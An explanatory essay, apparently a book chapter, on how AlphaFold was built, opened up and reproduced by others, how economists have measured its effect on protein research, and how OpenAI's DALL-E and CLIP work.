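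Another collection, BFD, was made for the project. It covers 2.2 billion sequences and relied on tools developed by Martin Steinegger of Seoul National University, a co-author of the paper. DeepMind released it, and several other CASP teams used it. When Jumper and his colleagues reran the CASP14 proteins without BFD, average accuracy fell by 0.4 points on a 100-point scale. It fell by 0.7 points without MGnify and by 6.1 without both. The two collections overlap so much that either could largely replace the other.

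The idea of inferring contacts from correlated changes also came from academia, where Debora Marks's group at Harvard Medical School was among those that developed it around 2010. CASP provided a clear target. John Moult of the University of Maryland, who co-founded the contest, thinks DeepMind picked protein folding because the company could find out "in a clean way" whether it had succeeded.

Baker's group and the other academic teams had the same archive and most of the same sequences, so public data can't explain the size of DeepMind's lead. The final training run doesn't explain it either. It took about 11 days on 64 of Google's TPU chips (128 cores). Google had used the same number of chips for BERT-large, but DeepMind's were newer and ran for nearly three times as long. A national supercomputing centre could have provided that much computing. The whole project used much more, since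 DeepMind trained a preliminary network, five final ones and an undisclosed number of trial versions.

Staff probably mattered more. The paper has 34 authors, all but Steinegger at DeepMind, and they worked on one system for years. Their tests removing components one at a time showed that many different mechanisms contributed to the accuracy. A team had to get all of them working together, which is hard for a university group whose members each need a separate project to publish.

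### AlphaFold 2 in the open

DeepMind released AlphaFold 2's inference code and weights with the paper in July 2021. At first the weights were for non-commercial use only, but from January 2022 companies could use them too. DeepMind did not release the training code, so AlphaFold 2 was open-weight but not fully open.

Most biologists never needed to run AlphaFold themselves. In the same month, DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI), a publicly funded centre near Cambridge, opened a free database of predicted structures for nearly all human proteins and for those of other well-studied organisms. A year later it covered more than 200 million proteins. *AlphaFold* (Hassabis, Jumper and colleagues, 2025) reports over 3 million users in more than 190 countries.

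DeepMind benefited from the openness as well. Almost immediately, outsiders discovered that simple changes to the input made AlphaFold 2 surprisingly good at predicting how two proteins fit together, which it hadn't been trained to do. DeepMind then trained a version for that task. Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) cite both successes as the reason for attempting a more general model in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*.

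### AlphaFold 3 and the missing code

AlphaFold 3 predicts how proteins combine with DNA, RNA and ligands, a class of small molecules that includes most drugs. DeepMind developed it with Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that Google's parent, Alphabet, spun out of DeepMind in 2021.

The new version relies less on the alignment, which passes through only four blocks. A simpler network, the pairformer, does most of the processing of the pair table. The structure module had been designed around amino acids and would have needed special rules for every other kind of molecule, so DeepMind replaced it with a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators. In training, the network receives the atoms' true positions with random noise added and has to recover the originals. It learns how neighbouring atoms fit together from examples with a little noise, and the overall shape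 from examples with a lot. To make a prediction, it starts with random positions and removes the noise in steps.

This method can produce an ordered structure for a part of a protein that has none. DeepMind reduced the problem by adding predictions from the older AlphaFold to the training data, which show such parts as long, loose loops. On a test of 428 proteins with ligands, AlphaFold 3 placed the ligand correctly far more often than standard docking programs, even though those programs received part of the true structure. It also clearly beat RoseTTAFold All-Atom, a general model that Baker's group had developed at the same time. For RNA, AlphaFold 3 was less accurate than the best CASP entry, which had used human experts.

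*Nature* published the paper on 8 May 2024 with pseudocode, which describes the algorithms step by step but can't be run on a computer. Instead of the code, DeepMind offered a free server for non-commercial use. Users could choose ligands only from a fixed list, so a chemist couldn't test a newly designed drug. DeepMind soon raised the daily limit from ten predictions to 20, and by 2025 it was 30, according to *A structural and functional bioinformatics study of QTY-designed retinylidene proteins*. That is plenty for a biologist studying one protein, but far too few to test the method or screen thousands of combinations.

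Ten scientists, including Wankowicz and Beltrao, protested in an open letter to *Nature*, *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*. They wrote that the AlphaFold 3 paper's level of disclosure suited "an announcement on a company website". One of the ten, Roland Dunbrack of the Fox Chase Cancer Center, had refereed the paper and asked repeatedly for the code without getting it. They also complained that turning the pseudocode into a working program would take months, and that outsiders might not be able to check the result against the original. The letter had more than 500 signatures when DeepMind promised to release the model for academic use within six months, and more than 1,000 by the end of May.

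*Nature* gave biosecurity as one factor in its decisions about code, in a statement reproduced in Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024). Biosecurity is a weak explanation in this case, because John Jumper, who led the AlphaFold team, had told journalists that DeepMind and Isomorphic consulted more than 50 experts and concluded that the benefits far outweighed the added risk, according to *AlphaFold 3 angst limited accessibility stirs outcry from researchers* in the biotechnology trade magazine GEN. DeepMind itself initially described the server as a balance between access for researchers and "protecting commercial interests", according to a *Nature* news story quoted in Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*.

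In an editorial, *Nature* argued more convincingly that private companies fund most of the world's research and publish little of it in journals, so journals should work with them to get it reviewed. Critics replied that the journal was holding academics to a stricter standard. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a systems biologist at Columbia University, told GEN that this might lower standards of openness across the field. The referees could not test the program, so the review was weaker than it should have been, but the paper and its pseudocode gave other groups a good deal to work with.

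An opinion piece in Undark, an online science magazine, warned that DeepMind's promise on social media wasn't binding. DeepMind kept the promise on time, releasing AlphaFold 3's code and weights on 11 November 2024. However, only non-commercial organisations may use the weights and the predictions made with them, as The Decoder's *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use* (2024) reports. Researchers must request the weights through a form, and access is "at Google DeepMind's sole discretion". They may not use copies from anyone else. According to its *AlphaFold 3* guide, Monash University in Australia supplies the code and databases on its computing cluster, but each researcher must get the weights from Google. The guide recommends legal advice for any project that may have commercial interests.

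### How others rebuilt AlphaFold

Other groups had started building alternatives long before the dispute. RoseTTAFold, from Baker's group, came out about seven months after CASP14, before DeepMind had published its method. Working from little more than DeepMind's conference presentation, the group designed its own network, which passes information between the sequence, the distances and the three-dimensional coordinates. Meta's ESMFold replaced the alignment with a language model trained on protein sequences.

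| System | Makers | Time taken | Who paid | Comparison with AlphaFold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoseTTAFold | University of Washington | 7 months from the CASP14 result | Public and charitable funders; Microsoft gave computing | Less accurate than AlphaFold 2 |
| OpenFold | Columbia, Harvard and partners | 11 months from AlphaFold 2's code to trained weights | Public grants; companies and research centres gave computing | Equals AlphaFold 2, with training code |
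| Chai-1 | Chai Discovery, a start-up | 4 months from the AlphaFold 3 paper | Investors, including OpenAI | 77% of ligands placed correctly, against 76% for AlphaFold 3 |
| Boltz-1 | Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) | 6 months from the AlphaFold 3 paper | Public and charitable funders | About equal to AlphaFold 3 |
| Protenix | ByteDance, the owner of TikTok | 8 months from the AlphaFold 3 paper to a full report | ByteDance | About equal to AlphaFold 3 |

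The comparisons come mostly from the developers' own tests, so differences of a point or two mean little. Comparing the times is also not entirely fair, because the later teams could reuse code and experience from OpenFold and other work on AlphaFold 2. Still, the open letter was right that working from the pseudocode would take other people months. *Nature* was also partly right that pseudocode would support reproduction, since three groups came close to AlphaFold 3's accuracy within eight months, and Chai-1 appeared before DeepMind had released anything more.

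Google's terms forbid commercial use of AlphaFold 3, but companies can use Chai-1, Boltz-1 and Protenix commercially. These alternatives therefore matter at least as much to small drug companies as to universities, and they make both less dependent on Google. Two of the three came from companies, so as a group they are better evidence of competition within industry than of universities' ability to keep up. The exception is Boltz-1, which a small university team built and released with its training code as well as its weights.

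Outsiders could train OpenFold, unlike the finished weights DeepMind had released, so AlQuraishi and his colleagues could directly test how changing the training data affected its predictions. They found that a network trained only on proteins made of spirals, called alpha helices, could still predict the rough geometry of beta sheets, the other common building block. This suggests that the method learns something general about how proteins fold. AlQuraishi also wanted to rebuild AlphaFold 3 so that others could train it on private data. His group began from the pseudocode in 2024 and released a preview of OpenFold3 in October 2025, about 17 months after the AlphaFold 3 paper.

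Isomorphic has shared much less about its next system, which it calls a drug design engine. In February 2026 the company published test results but kept the model private and didn't describe its design in enough detail for anyone to rebuild it. Isomorphic uses its technology in its own drug projects and has partnerships with the drug companies Novartis and Eli Lilly. It has no obvious reason to give the engine to competitors, and because it didn't present the system in a journal that requires code, scientists couldn't complain to an editor.

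### The end of the AlphaFold team

In July 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that DeepMind had broken up the AlphaFold team. Most of the original authors had moved to other projects over the previous year, including Google's Gemini models, enzyme design and nuclear fusion. Others had gone to Isomorphic. Nearly a quarter of DeepMind's full-time authors on the original papers had left the company, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic*.

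Jumper, who had shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, was among those leaving. In June he announced that he was moving to Anthropic, and both companies confirmed it (Constantin, 2026, *Nobel laureate John Jumper is leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic*). Two other AlphaFold researchers, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, were to join him there. Jumper and Adler had stopped working on proteins earlier in the year, when they joined a team trying to improve the coding ability of Google's AI.

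DeepMind confirmed the reassignments and said many had happened more than a year earlier. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads its science research, told the *Financial Times* that for nine years the laboratory had organised its work around "grand challenges" with concrete goals, and that "the strategy has evolved". DeepMind now also builds general systems based on Gemini to help scientists and eventually automate parts of their work.

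Money may have played a part. Hassabis's decision to give AlphaFold away had reportedly caused friction at Google because it brought prestige but little direct revenue, according to Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed*. In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as head of DeepMind to become Alphabet's chief scientist. He wrote in Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that he planned to give more of his time to Isomorphic.

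The database and the server both remained available. The database is more likely to stay available, because EMBL-EBI hosts it and the predictions are free to download, whereas Google runs the server and could close it.

Moult and Marks, whose work had helped make AlphaFold possible, weren't worried. "Why would you carry on if you were already done?" Marks asked. Moult doubted that the breakup would have a serious effect, "because other people are now doing it, too". These are only two scientists' opinions, but the existence of OpenFold, Boltz and the others supports them. Moult also said that several related problems were far from solved. Many proteins switch between shapes as they work, and researchers still struggle to predict those shapes or how other molecules will bind to these proteins. Binding is what drug companies most want to predict, so they have good reason to keep any solution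 to themselves.

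## How AlphaFold 2 changed what biologists study

In July 2021, DeepMind and EMBL-EBI opened a free database with predicted structures for about 365,000 proteins, most of which nobody had solved by experiment. The predictions were released all at once, and their accuracy had surprised even specialists. Such sudden changes are rare in science, and at least eight groups, most of them economists, have used this one to measure how a company's AI model affects other people's research.

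Studies of AlphaFold 2's effect largely agree that biologists now write more about proteins that had no known structure, but disagree about whether laboratories also run more experiments on unfamiliar proteins.

### How difference-in-differences works

Most of the research teams used difference-in-differences, as Miserocchi and colleagues did for job moves, and compared the change in an affected group with the change in a group that AlphaFold affected little or not at all. Counting papers before and after July 2021 wouldn't isolate AlphaFold's effect, because the number of papers changes from year to year and many laboratories were resuming work in 2021 after the pandemic closures.

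Suppose that papers about proteins with known structures rise from 100 to 110 a year, and papers about all other proteins rise from 50 to 66. A prediction adds little to a structure that biologists already have, so the 10% growth in the first group is an estimate of how much the second would have grown without AlphaFold. At that rate, the second group would have reached 55 papers, so 66 is 20% more than expected.

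The method assumes that both groups would have grown at the same rate if DeepMind had released nothing. Nobody can observe that, but researchers can check whether the groups grew at similar rates in earlier years. If they did, the assumption is more plausible.

A relative rise can occur even when the total amount of research falls. If papers about proteins with known structures instead fall from 100 to 90, and papers about other proteins rise from 50 to 54, the relative rise is again 20% (1.08/0.90), but the total drops from 150 papers to 144.

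### More papers on unsolved proteins

*How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) applied this method to 546,646 proteins from Swiss-Prot, a database in which trained biologists link each protein to the important papers about it. Only about 8% of these proteins had an experimental structure before AlphaFold 2's release. Hill and Stein compared papers from 2017 to 2024 on the solved proteins with those on the unsolved ones, excluding papers that reported a new structure.

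Before the release, solved proteins had 9 to 18 times as many papers on average as unsolved ones, depending on how one counts papers about several proteins. Nobody would expect two such different groups to gain the same number of papers each year, so Hill and Stein compared growth rates. In simplified form, their model is:

expected papers = e^(a + b·U + c·P + d·U·P)

U is 1 for an unsolved protein and 0 for a solved one, and P is 1 after the release and 0 before it. Papers on solved proteins grow by a factor of e^c and papers on unsolved proteins by e^(c+d), so the second factor is e^d times the first. In the invented example, d would be about 0.18. For one of their measures, Hill and Stein estimated d at 0.201, a relative rise of 22%.

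Research on proteins with unsolved structures rose by 16–25% relative to research on those with solved structures, depending on which of three methods was used to count papers. By 2024 the difference had reached 35–40%. The two groups had followed similar trends before the release. Papers on what proteins do increased first. Papers on disease, interactions between proteins and two other subjects began to increase around 2023 and had risen by 60–100% by 2024. Of the six largest categories, only research on phenotypes (an organism's observable traits) showed no clear shift.

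One of the papers in Hill and Stein's data came from the biochemist Andrea Pauli, whose laboratory studies fertilisation in zebrafish. Her group knew that fertilisation required Bouncer, a protein on the egg's surface, but didn't know how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold predicted the structure of Tmem81, a protein with no experimentally solved structure and no known role in reproduction. The prediction led the group to suspect that Tmem81 and two other sperm proteins join to recognise Bouncer, and further experiments supported this. Swiss-Prot's curators linked the paper to eight proteins, so one of Hill and Stein's measures counts it eight times, and another counts it as an eighth of a paper for each protein.

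The result holds under a stricter definition of "unsolved", but the rise shrank to 7–17% when Hill and Stein also counted a protein as solved if it shared at least 30% of its sequence with a solved relative. They also compared short unsolved proteins on either side of 15 amino acids, the length below which DeepMind had published no predictions. Research on those with predictions rose about 14-fold relative to the rest, but the plausible range for 2024 ran from twofold to 200-fold, which is too wide to establish much beyond the direction of the effect.

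By 2024, about 2% of the protein papers cited at least one of the three papers that users of AlphaFold are supposed to cite. The rate was about 50% higher for unsolved proteins than for solved ones, which Hill and Stein take as a sign that AlphaFold caused the shift. But even if every citing paper on an unsolved protein existed because of AlphaFold, these papers would explain a rise of only about 3% in papers on unsolved proteins. Either most biologists who benefited from a prediction didn't cite it, or something else contributed to the shift. Hill and Stein acknowledge that authors may leave the citation out.

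In *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, Sun, Choi and Yin (2026) found a similar shift in a different set of papers. They used a small OpenAI language model to pick out 248,191 biomedical papers that drew on structural knowledge. The share of these papers on genes with no experimental structure had been falling until 2021. By 2025 it was 5.6 percentage points above the earlier trend. The rise was 5.2 points when compared with papers that didn't use structural knowledge. Attention to long-neglected human genes also stopped falling.

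This is weaker support for Hill and Stein than it appears. Before 2021, a biologist working on an unsolved protein often had no structure to use, so their paper would usually have been in the comparison group. If the same biologist later consulted AlphaFold, their next paper would count as using structural knowledge. The share of unsolved genes among papers that used structural knowledge would then rise even if nobody had switched proteins. Hill and Stein avoid this problem by sorting the proteins once, according to whether each had a structure before the release.

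### No sign yet of new drug research

Most drugs work by binding to a protein, so many people hoped that the predictions would lead to new medicines. Because drugs take so long to be approved, Hill and Stein looked instead at an early step, in which chemists test whether small molecules bind to a protein or change its activity. The public database ChEMBL collects these tests from papers and patents. Hill and Stein found no significant increase in these tests for unsolved proteins in the three years after the release.

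The estimate is imprecise because only 1% of the proteins in the sample had any such test. ChEMBL also omits most of drug companies' private work, so companies may already be working on proteins that don't appear in it.

Hill and Stein think the more likely explanation is that a structure isn't enough. Before chemists spend money on testing molecules, they want evidence that the protein plays a part in a disease, which takes experiments in cells and animals. The rise in disease-related papers on unsolved proteins may mean that this evidence is coming, though Hill and Stein call this speculation. They doubt another possible explanation, that structural biologists had already solved nearly all the proteins worth targeting. A programme of the US National Institutes of Health estimated that drugs could act on as many as 4,500 proteins, and approved drugs target only about 15% of them.

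### Why laboratories still solve structures

Structural biologists, who had the most to lose from AlphaFold, have carried on much as they did before its release. Hill and Stein examined 61,638 structures deposited in the Protein Data Bank between 2017 and early 2024, and found that laboratories deposited them at about the same rate after the release, or slightly faster. *Cell*, *Nature* and *Science* also published papers on new structures about as often as before. Near the end of the period, over 60% of the deposits used data collected after the release, so laboratories weren't just finishing old projects.

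This is partly because the predictions aren't good enough for every purpose. In a comparison with experimental data described by Berkeley Lab, even AlphaFold's most confident predictions had about twice the errors of high-quality experimental structures. About 10% of these predictions had errors serious enough to make the affected parts useless for drug discovery. AlphaFold 2 also doesn't account for ligands, which can change a protein's shape when they bind to it.

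Hill and Stein mention the less flattering possibility that experts with years of training prefer to keep doing what they are good at. They take the journals' continued interest as some evidence against this, but it isn't strong evidence because the referees of such papers are often structural biologists too.

AlphaFold has clearly changed how biologists work. Nearly three-quarters of the structures came from X-ray crystallography, in which researchers fire X-rays at a crystal of the protein and calculate the structure from the pattern of scattered rays. The pattern lacks some of the information needed for the calculation, so researchers usually start from the known structure of a similar protein and adjust it to fit the data, a method called molecular replacement. Until 2021, this worked only if somebody had already solved a similar protein's structure.

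A predicted structure can now replace the solved structure of a related protein as the starting point for molecular replacement. Among proteins with no detectable solved relative, just under half of X-ray structures relied on molecular replacement before AlphaFold 2's release, and the share then rose by 21 percentage points. By early 2024, over half of the molecular-replacement structures without a close solved relative started from an AlphaFold prediction, compared with about 10% of those that had one. These last two figures cover only deposits that named their starting structure. AlphaFold is therefore most useful to experimenters for proteins unlike those already in the archive, so one would expect more work on unfamiliar proteins.

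### First structures and follow-ups

Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, found the opposite. They followed 530,495 Swiss-Prot proteins, with 93,522 deposited structures, from 2017 to 2025. AlphaFold 2 had predicted structures for nearly all of these proteins, so there was no comparison group without predictions. Instead, they compared proteins by prediction quality. AlphaFold 2 scores its confidence in each amino acid from 0 to 100, and they defined a protein's coverage as the share of its amino acids that score at least 70. They then tested whether experiments increased more after the release on proteins with higher coverage.

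| Type of deposited structure | Change for full coverage relative to none |
|---|---|
| All structures | +41% |
| Follow-ups on proteins solved before 2017 | +64% |
| New shapes of proteins already in the archive | +41% |
| Structures with a biologically relevant ligand | +22% |
| First structure in a family of similar proteins | −49% |
| Folds that nobody had seen before | −62% |

The estimates suggest that laboratories did more work on familiar proteins and less on unfamiliar ones. Mohnen and Gans explain this with two opposing effects. A prediction lowers the cost of experiments that need a rough structure to start from, such as finding out how a known protein changes shape when a drug binds to it, and this is the main effect on follow-up studies. It also removes much of the value of determining a protein's structure for the first time, because it already provides the rough structure that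 would have been the main result.

These percentages overstate the typical effect because they compare a fully covered protein with one that has no coverage. Average coverage is 87%, and few proteins are close to zero. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best-covered and worst-covered quarters of proteins differ by about 0.39. If full coverage multiplies deposits by 1.41, that difference multiplies them by 1.41^0.39, or about 1.14, which is a 14% rise for all structures. The same calculation gives a 21% rise for follow-ups.

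The 41% figure for all structures also depends on statistical adjustments. In the raw data, deposits rose most for the proteins that AlphaFold 2 predicted worst. Mohnen and Gans attribute this largely to cryo-electron microscopy, which images frozen proteins. The technique had recently become much better at imaging large proteins and those in cell membranes, two groups that AlphaFold 2 tends to predict less well. Mohnen and Gans therefore adjusted for seven characteristics, including a protein's length and whether it sits in a membrane. These adjustments are reasonable, but the rise in follow-ups is more convincing because it is visible without them.

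The finding on first structures is the least certain. The estimated chance of solving a previously unsolved protein fell by 31% for full coverage, but Mohnen and Gans also found a decline when they ran the analysis as if the release had happened in 2016. Laboratories had apparently begun to run out of easy targets before AlphaFold 2 existed, so Mohnen and Gans say only that first structures did not rise. High coverage made a first structure more likely if the protein had a close solved relative, and less likely if it was remote from anything solved.

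### Evidence that experimenters explored more

Sun and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion from all 245,396 entries in the Protein Data Bank. They sorted the proteins into clusters whose members share at least 70% of their sequence. They counted a structure as novel if nobody had deposited one from the same cluster before the preceding year. Before AlphaFold 2, the share of novel structures in an average project fell by 1.2 percentage points a year. Afterwards it stopped falling, and by late 2024 it was 4.4 points above the old trend.

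The change was concentrated in proteins that AlphaFold 2 predicted with high confidence, and in papers that cited it. The citing papers dealt with 38% more novel proteins than other papers from the same years. Their structures were of lower quality on average, but the difference disappeared when Sun and colleagues compared structures based on equally sharp X-ray data. The average was most likely lower because people were using AlphaFold for harder proteins.

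Sun and colleagues don't claim to have isolated AlphaFold's effect. At the same time, laboratories were reopening after the pandemic and other AI tools for proteins were appearing. Sun and colleagues also calculated the 4.4 points by assuming that the old decline would have continued in a straight line, which becomes less certain with every year after 2021.

Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, used citations to identify researchers who had built on AlphaFold 2 and matched them with other structural biologists who had similar careers beforehand. Those who built on AlphaFold 2 submitted 45–49% more experimental structures, and their structures tended to be less like earlier ones. Researchers who had adopted other recent advances in the field didn't favor unusual structures as consistently.

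The matching can't remove every difference between the two groups. A scientist with a new grant, or with plans to study an unusual protein, has more reason to try AlphaFold. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson say they cannot establish strict causal links. Citations are also a poor measure of use, as they were for BERT.

### Which results can be reconciled

The four groups use the word "new" for different things and compare it with different baselines.

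| Study | What it counts | What is new | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hill and Stein | Papers other than reports of structures | A protein with no structure before July 2021 | Papers on solved proteins |
| Mohnen and Gans | Deposited structures | The first structure of a protein, family or fold | Proteins that AlphaFold 2 predicted less well |
| Sun and colleagues | Deposited structures | A protein from a cluster without earlier structures | The trend before AlphaFold 2 |
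| Ampudia Vicente and Richardson | Deposited structures | A structure unlike earlier ones | Researchers who didn't build on AlphaFold 2 |

Some of the disagreements disappear once the studies' different measures are taken into account. Hill and Stein found that total deposits hardly changed, while Mohnen and Gans found a 41% rise for well-predicted proteins relative to poorly predicted ones. Both can be true if laboratories run the same number of experiments but choose different proteins. A flat total is also compatible with the higher output of people who use AlphaFold, especially if they were already on course to produce more.

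The rise in papers on unsolved proteins is also compatible with the lack of new first structures. A biologist who can download a good prediction has less need to wait for a crystallographer, so AlphaFold 2 could lead to more research on a protein and fewer attempts to solve its structure. Pauli's group, for example, needed only a prediction of Tmem81 to form its hypothesis.

Sun and colleagues' findings are harder to reconcile with those of Mohnen and Gans, because both studies counted deposited structures. Their definitions may explain some of the difference. Sun and colleagues use a 70% threshold for novelty, so a protein that shares 60% of its sequence with a solved one can count as novel. Mohnen and Gans group proteins at 50%, so they would probably put the same protein in a family that already has a structure. If laboratories moved from known proteins to their near relatives, Sun and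 colleagues would count this as exploration, while Mohnen and Gans would see researchers staying within known families. However, Sun and colleagues report that other thresholds gave similar results, which makes this explanation less likely.

Timing may explain more of the difference between the two findings. Suppose the share of projects on new proteins is 40%, 38%, 36% and 34% in the four years before the release, then stays at 34%. The decline has stopped, as Sun and colleagues found, but a comparison of the two periods would still show a fall in the average from 37% to 34%. Mohnen and Gans's test with the false release date suggests that their estimate includes a decline of this kind, which began before the release.

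Sun and colleagues found that the shift towards novel proteins was concentrated among those whose structures AlphaFold 2 predicted with high confidence. Mohnen and Gans found no increase in first structures for these proteins, and many more follow-ups, which should have made the novel share fall faster. The two findings still conflict unless the difference comes from the proteins each group included. Mohnen and Gans used only proteins that were in Swiss-Prot before 2017, whereas Sun and colleagues used the whole archive. Neither group has tested its method on the other's sample.

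Qian (2026), as summarised by Hill and Stein, found that experimenters turned away from proteins that AlphaFold 2 predicts very well, especially those that few other scientists need. Hill and Stein found hardly any such shift across the whole field. The average confidence score of the proteins in new deposits fell by only one point, compared with a usual spread of more than ten. Mohnen and Gans suggest that the effect depends on the experimental method. Qian found the decline in X-ray work on proteins with very high scores. Mohnen and Gans found the clearest growth in cryo-electron microscopy, where a predicted structure saves more effort, but their estimate for X-ray work was too uncertain to show whether it rose or fell.

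The evidence so far is stronger for a shift in papers than for any shift in experiments. Hill and Stein compare groups that were fixed in advance and followed similar trends before the release, and the effect appears under several definitions. Whether deposited structures shifted still depends on which ones count as new.

### Google's connections with the studies

Google DeepMind has links to all four of these studies, most closely to the one by Ampudia Vicente and Richardson of the Innovation Growth Lab, which researches innovation policy. The lab's *Impacts of AI in Science* describes the work as a commissioned project supported by Google DeepMind, and says the lab kept full control of the methods, analysis and report.

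The other links are looser. Canada's Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council funded Mohnen and Gans. They thank Yossi Matias of Google and Juan Mateos-Garcia, whose affiliations they list as Google DeepMind and the British innovation charity Nesta. Hill and Stein thank Mateos-Garcia for comments and name no funder in their acknowledgements. Sun and colleagues declare no competing interests. They thank Mateos-Garcia, Richardson, Hill, Stein and the audience at a seminar they gave at Google DeepMind.

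The conclusions don't simply follow the company's interests. Mohnen and Gans received advice from two people at Google but published the least favourable result. Still, the commissioned study controls least well for differences between AlphaFold users and other researchers, so its novelty figures deserve less weight than the rest. The field is also small, and the acknowledgements show that several of the people measuring AlphaFold's effects have commented on one another's work, so their papers are less independent than they appear.

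### Which scientists gained

Yu (2026), in *The Impacts of AI at Scale*, compared structural biologists with life scientists in other fields. After AlphaFold 2 became available, structural biologists published about as many papers as before, but their new projects received 10% more citations and moved away from their earlier topics. They also published 4% more in high-impact journals. The gap between highly cited and less-cited researchers widened, and the highly cited ones were twice as likely to successfully incorporate AlphaFold 2 into their research.

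The researchers leading protein structure papers also became more experienced on average. This could mean beginners now find it harder to lead such work, perhaps because a routine structure is no longer enough for a substantial paper.

Divakaruni, Bares and Phalippou (2025), in *AI-qualizing Science*, were more hopeful about inequality and credited AlphaFold with lowering the barriers to good research. They ranked 500 universities and divided them into four tiers, each with a quarter of the papers in 17 top journals from 2013 to 2018. The top tier had 12 universities and the bottom tier had 364. In structural biology, the bottom tier's share rose from just over 24% to nearly 29% within two years of the first AlphaFold's success at CASP in 2018, and reached 30% by 2023.

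The timing makes that hard to accept for structural biology. Most of the rise came before AlphaFold 2's release, when biologists had no database of predictions and the first AlphaFold wasn't accurate enough to replace experiments. The evidence is better for other protein research, where the bottom tier's share was flat from 2018 until AlphaFold 2 arrived, then rose from 26% to 30% in two years. Papers in the same journals that weren't about proteins showed no such change.

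This needn't contradict Yu, because one study is about individual scientists and their citations, and the other is about universities and where their staff publish. Well-cited scientists at less famous universities could have gained the most, which would widen the gap between scientists while narrowing the gap between universities.

The earliest reaction came from academics who had been trying to predict protein structures themselves. In *Responding to Advances in AI* (2024), Cavalli studied how laboratories that took part in CASP responded after the first AlphaFold beat them in 2018. He expected generalist laboratory heads to shrink their groups and specialists to expand theirs. According to Hill and Stein's summary, laboratories run by life-science specialists hired more computer scientists. DeepMind's success affected whom these academics employed well before a free database was available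 to influence which proteins they studied.

### Today's experiments as training data

Later prediction systems will be trained partly on the structures that laboratories are solving now, so if AlphaFold 2 changes which experiments people choose, it also changes the training data for its successors. Mohnen and Gans worry that this feedback could narrow the range of structures in the archive. Scientists use a model where it makes their work cheaper, their results add data in the areas the model already covers, and the next model is again strongest in those areas.

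They describe the problem as a missing reward. Suppose an experiment is worth v to the laboratory that does it and t to everyone who later trains a model on the result. The laboratory receives only a fraction θ of t, so it ranks experiments by v + θt instead of their full value to society, v + t. The missing reward is the difference, (1 − θ)t.

In an invented example, a follow-up has v = 10 and t = 1, and the first structure in an unexplored family has v = 8 and t = 5. Society gains 11 from the follow-up and 13 from the first structure, but a laboratory that gets no credit for training data compares only v and chooses the follow-up. It would prefer the first structure only if it received more than half of the training value. A better prediction strengthens the laboratory's preference for the follow-up if it raises v for the follow-up and lowers v for the first structure, as Mohnen and Gans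 think AlphaFold 2 did.

The new experiments are still useful as training data, because AlphaFold 3 and similar systems need the structures with ligands and the new shapes that laboratories now deposit in greater numbers. Mohnen and Gans accept that the archive has become richer in these respects. They measured what went into the archive, not how well any later model performed, so the harm remains a prediction.

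A shortage of new folds may not hold models back. The OpenFold team's experiment with helices suggests that such networks need less variety than one might think, and AlphaFold's own predictions can serve as extra training examples. In *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough*, the blogger couteiral accepts that structural data is growing slowly but finds it "hard to believe data is the true bottleneck", given how much money the companies have. The post also reports that Demis Hassabis doesn't see data as the problem.

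If Mohnen and Gans are right, the remedy is to pay for experiments on remote proteins through grants, prizes or public consortia. One precedent is the Protein Structure Initiative, an American programme that ran from 2000 to 2017 and chose targets from large protein families with no known structure. The work was slow, fewer than 3% of the chosen proteins reached the Protein Data Bank, and each structure cost roughly $66,000 to $138,000. Mohnen and Gans think that companies developing the next prediction systems may have their own reasons to pay for such data. At present those companies can download whatever public laboratories deposit, but the laboratories have no matching right to the models trained on it.

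## DALL-E and the open image models built in response

In January 2021, OpenAI announced DALL-E, a program that makes pictures from written descriptions. OpenAI had collected 250 million captioned images from the internet and didn't share them. Biologists who wanted to rebuild AlphaFold could train on a public archive of protein structures, but computer scientists had no comparable archive of captioned images. Outsiders had to assemble one before they could build a rival to DALL-E on the same scale.

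### Pictures as sequences of tokens

University groups had generated pictures from captions since 2015, usually by training on fairly small datasets such as MS-COCO, which has about 330,000 captioned photographs. In *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation*, Ramesh, Pavlov and colleagues (2021) asked whether the size of datasets and models was limiting progress. They trained DALL-E, a Transformer with 12 billion parameters, on captioned pictures, with each caption and its picture joined into a single sequence. It learned to predict each item in the sequence from those before it, as GPT-3 does with text.

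Representing the image as pixels would make that sequence far too long. A colour image of 256 × 256 pixels has 196,608 values, because each pixel needs three numbers. OpenAI therefore trained a separate network to compress each image into a 32 × 32 grid of tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 8,192, and to turn the grids back into images. Each grid has 1,024 tokens, which shortens the sequence by a factor of 192. The compression sometimes loses fine detail, such as the texture of a cat's fur or the writing on a shop front.

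In training, the Transformer received up to 256 text tokens followed by the 1,024 image tokens. To make a new picture, it started from the caption alone and generated image tokens one at a time until the grid was full. It could combine things that rarely appear together, such as a tapir and an accordion, though not reliably.

Ramesh and his co-authors usually generated 512 candidates for each caption and used another OpenAI model, CLIP, to select the best. With captions from MS-COCO, human judges found DALL-E's picture more realistic than an earlier system's in 90% of comparisons. That result depends on CLIP's selection as well as DALL-E, so it overstates what the Transformer could do alone.

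### How CLIP matches captions and pictures

CLIP scores how well a caption fits a picture. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained two networks together, one that turns an image into a list of numbers and one that does the same for a caption. The similarity of two lists is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Each training step uses 32,768 images with their captions, so only 32,768 of the more than one billion possible pairings are correct.

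For each image, CLIP converts its similarities to all the captions (s₁, s₂ and so on) into probabilities:

probability of caption i = e^(sᵢ/τ) / (e^(s₁/τ) + e^(s₂/τ) + …)

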